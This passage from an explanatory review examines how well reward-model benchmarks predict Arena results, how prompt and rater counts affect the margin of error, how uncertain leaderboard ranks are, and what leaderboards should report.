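| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The original Llama-3.1-8B scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models brought no improvement. The best one added 38 points, so voters would choose its copy over the original about 55% of the time.

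Accuracy on the human votes predicted the Arena scores best, with a correlation of 0.77, while rank correlation barely predicted them. Skywork-Gemma-27B ranked the 20 models better than the other eight reward models, but it had the lowest accuracy on the votes, and its copy scored near the bottom in the Arena.

A reward model can rank 20 models accurately and still be poor at training one. To rank them, it only needs to identify which models tend to write good answers, but training requires it to distinguish between 16 answers that the same model wrote to the same prompt.

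Accuracy on the votes predicted the results better than scores on the questions with checkable answers did. RewardBench, the standard benchmark for reward models at the time, correlated negatively with the results. However, the team had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, so the models' RewardBench scores may have been too similar to predict anything.

With only nine reward models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also tested 49 combinations of metric and prompt category, so the best result is probably partly luck, as it is when a developer picks its best variant on Arena. A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories was a slightly better predictor than its average accuracy, with a correlation of 0.80. The researchers suggest that training exploits any kind of prompt on which the reward model is weak. This is plausible,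 but nine models are too few to distinguish 0.80 from 0.77.

The check used newly trained models and new votes but drew on the same population, since the benchmark votes, the final votes and most of the training prompts came from Arena. The same design would test transfer more directly if the final votes came from, for example, a company's own customers.

### How many prompts and raters

The usual margin of error for a win rate assumes that every vote is independent. With 500 prompts and one vote on each, a win rate of 55% has a margin of 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 500), or about 4.4 points.

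Collecting ten votes on each of 50 prompts also gives 500 votes, but votes on the same prompt tend to agree. If m is the number of votes per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them, the margin grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 50 prompts receive ten votes each and votes on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the margin of error is about 8.4 points, which is √3.7, or 1.92, times the margin for independent votes. The 500 votes give only as much precision as about 135 independent ones. Even with unlimited votes on the same 50 prompts, the margin would still be about 7.6 points, so an evaluation with a fixed budget should usually add prompts rather than votes per prompt.

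Raters need similar treatment, because one person's votes also resemble one another. Educational testing handles this with generalisability theory, which *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) adapts to model judges. The method splits the variation in ratings into parts that come from the tasks, the raters and their combinations, then calculates how many tasks and raters a reliable result needs. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), scores from two writing tasks and two raters had a reliability of 0.81 when the raters were human and 0.71 when they were AI, where 1 is perfect. Adding tasks raised reliability for both kinds of rater.

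*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) estimated these numbers from real votes. More than 1,900 people made over 120,000 comparisons of seven text-to-speech systems in ten Indian languages. Each person judged 150 randomly chosen sentences, so their interests did not affect which sentences they heard.

Anand and colleagues then checked how small a sample would reproduce the full ranking with a correlation of at least 0.95. They needed about 100 raters for seven systems but 200 for five. Five systems may have needed more raters because swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation to 0.90, which misses the target, while the same swap among seven systems lowers it only to 0.96. With 200 raters, stable rankings required about 1,000 sentences for five or seven systems and 500 for three.

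These numbers are probably too low for leading chatbots, because the speech systems' scores ranged from 806 to 1129, a far wider spread than among the top models on Arena. The numbers also describe only how well a sample reproduces the ranking from the same pool of sentences. Speech 2.8 HD came fifth overall but first on the stress-test sentences, so a different selection of sentences could produce a different ranking.

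These calculations don't cover a change in the mix of prompts. In the earlier example, reducing the share of easy prompts from 80% to 20% lowered A's win rate by 15 points, which exceeds both the 4.4-point and the 8.4-point margin. More sophisticated methods have the same limit. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) combines human votes with a model judge's predictions, and its guarantees assume that all prompts come from one fixed distribution.

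### Uncertain ranks and influential votes

A rank can be much less certain than the score it is based on. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) calculate a range of plausible ranks for each model by counting how many other models are significantly better and how many are significantly worse, after correcting for the number of comparisons.

This method ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly first among 45 models in Arena's 2025 votes. OpenAI's o3 was second, but its true rank could have been anywhere from 2nd to 7th. Minimax-m1 was 19th, but its true rank could have been anywhere from 11th to 24th.

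These intervals concern the prompts that Arena's visitors sent. Neuhof and Benjamini propose a *prediction interval* for a model's rank on a new task, built from its rank intervals on many earlier tasks. More votes make the model's rank on the earlier tasks more certain, but they don't necessarily narrow the prediction interval, because the model may really rank high on some tasks and low on others.

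The prediction interval assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the old ones, and its guarantee can be weak. In a test on academic subjects, Neuhof and Benjamini chose settings under which the interval is guaranteed only a 45% chance of containing the true rank on a new subject. They did not calculate prediction intervals for Arena because its prompt categories overlap.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes they could remove to change which model ranked first. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough to put one version of GPT-4 ahead of another in first place.

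In both votes, the version in second place had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Surprising results change Bradley–Terry scores more than expected ones do. If a model is expected to win 95% of the time, a loss moves its score almost twice as much as a loss to an equal.

The result is a worst case, because the researchers searched for the most damaging votes. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that changing up to 30 votes at random barely affected the ranking. When they required the overtaking model's confidence interval to lie entirely above the other's, a swap took about 13 times as many changes on average. The two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied, so their swap would not have misled a reader who treated them as tied.

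MT-Bench was much more robust, since changing which model ranked first required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that this is because experts judged carefully designed questions. But MT-Bench compared only six models, and a larger gap between the top two would have the same effect. Huang, Shen and colleagues advise sites to collect voters' confidence and filter out uninformative prompts. Filtering would make the ranking more stable, but it would move the prompts further from what visitors ask, as it did for Arena-Hard.

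### What leaderboards should report

Wei-Jung Huang's paper proposes that a leaderboard state which systems it compared, on what mix of tasks and by whose judgement, and how large a difference matters. Each pair of systems then gets the first of these labels that applies:

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | The target includes tasks that one system never attempted | Llama on part of AgentRewardBench |
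| Verifier-sensitive | Experts and a cheaper judge pick different winners | Experts chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-4o-mini chose GPT-4o |
| Underpowered | The interval includes a tie, or the gap is under 2 points | 39 of the 45 pairs in SWE-bench Verified's top ten |
| Target-sensitive | A different mix of tasks reverses the winner or clearly changes the gap | 1 of the 45 pairs |
| Stable | None of the above | 5 of the 45 pairs |

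SWE-bench Verified tests coding agents on 500 tasks from 12 software projects, and the labels here are based on a mix that gives each project equal weight. They probably understate how much the mix matters, because the "underpowered" label is assigned first and most pairs were too close to call. Reweighting moved the gap by at least 2 points for 31 of the 45 pairs.

Patel and colleagues would also require results from repeated runs, the raw records, at least one test on unfamiliar tasks, and a check that does not rely on a model judge. Much of their evidence comes from unpublished project reports on a single industrial benchmark, so it is weak support for general rules. The rules are still sensible, and some sites already follow some of them. Termignon and colleagues describe compar:IA's rankings as indicative and warn that they depend on the site's prompts, its users and who chooses to vote.

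The most useful addition to reported win rates would be a table of results by subset, with the number of prompts and evaluators behind each figure. A hospital could then work out the win rate for its own mix of requests, or see that the test contained no medical prompts.
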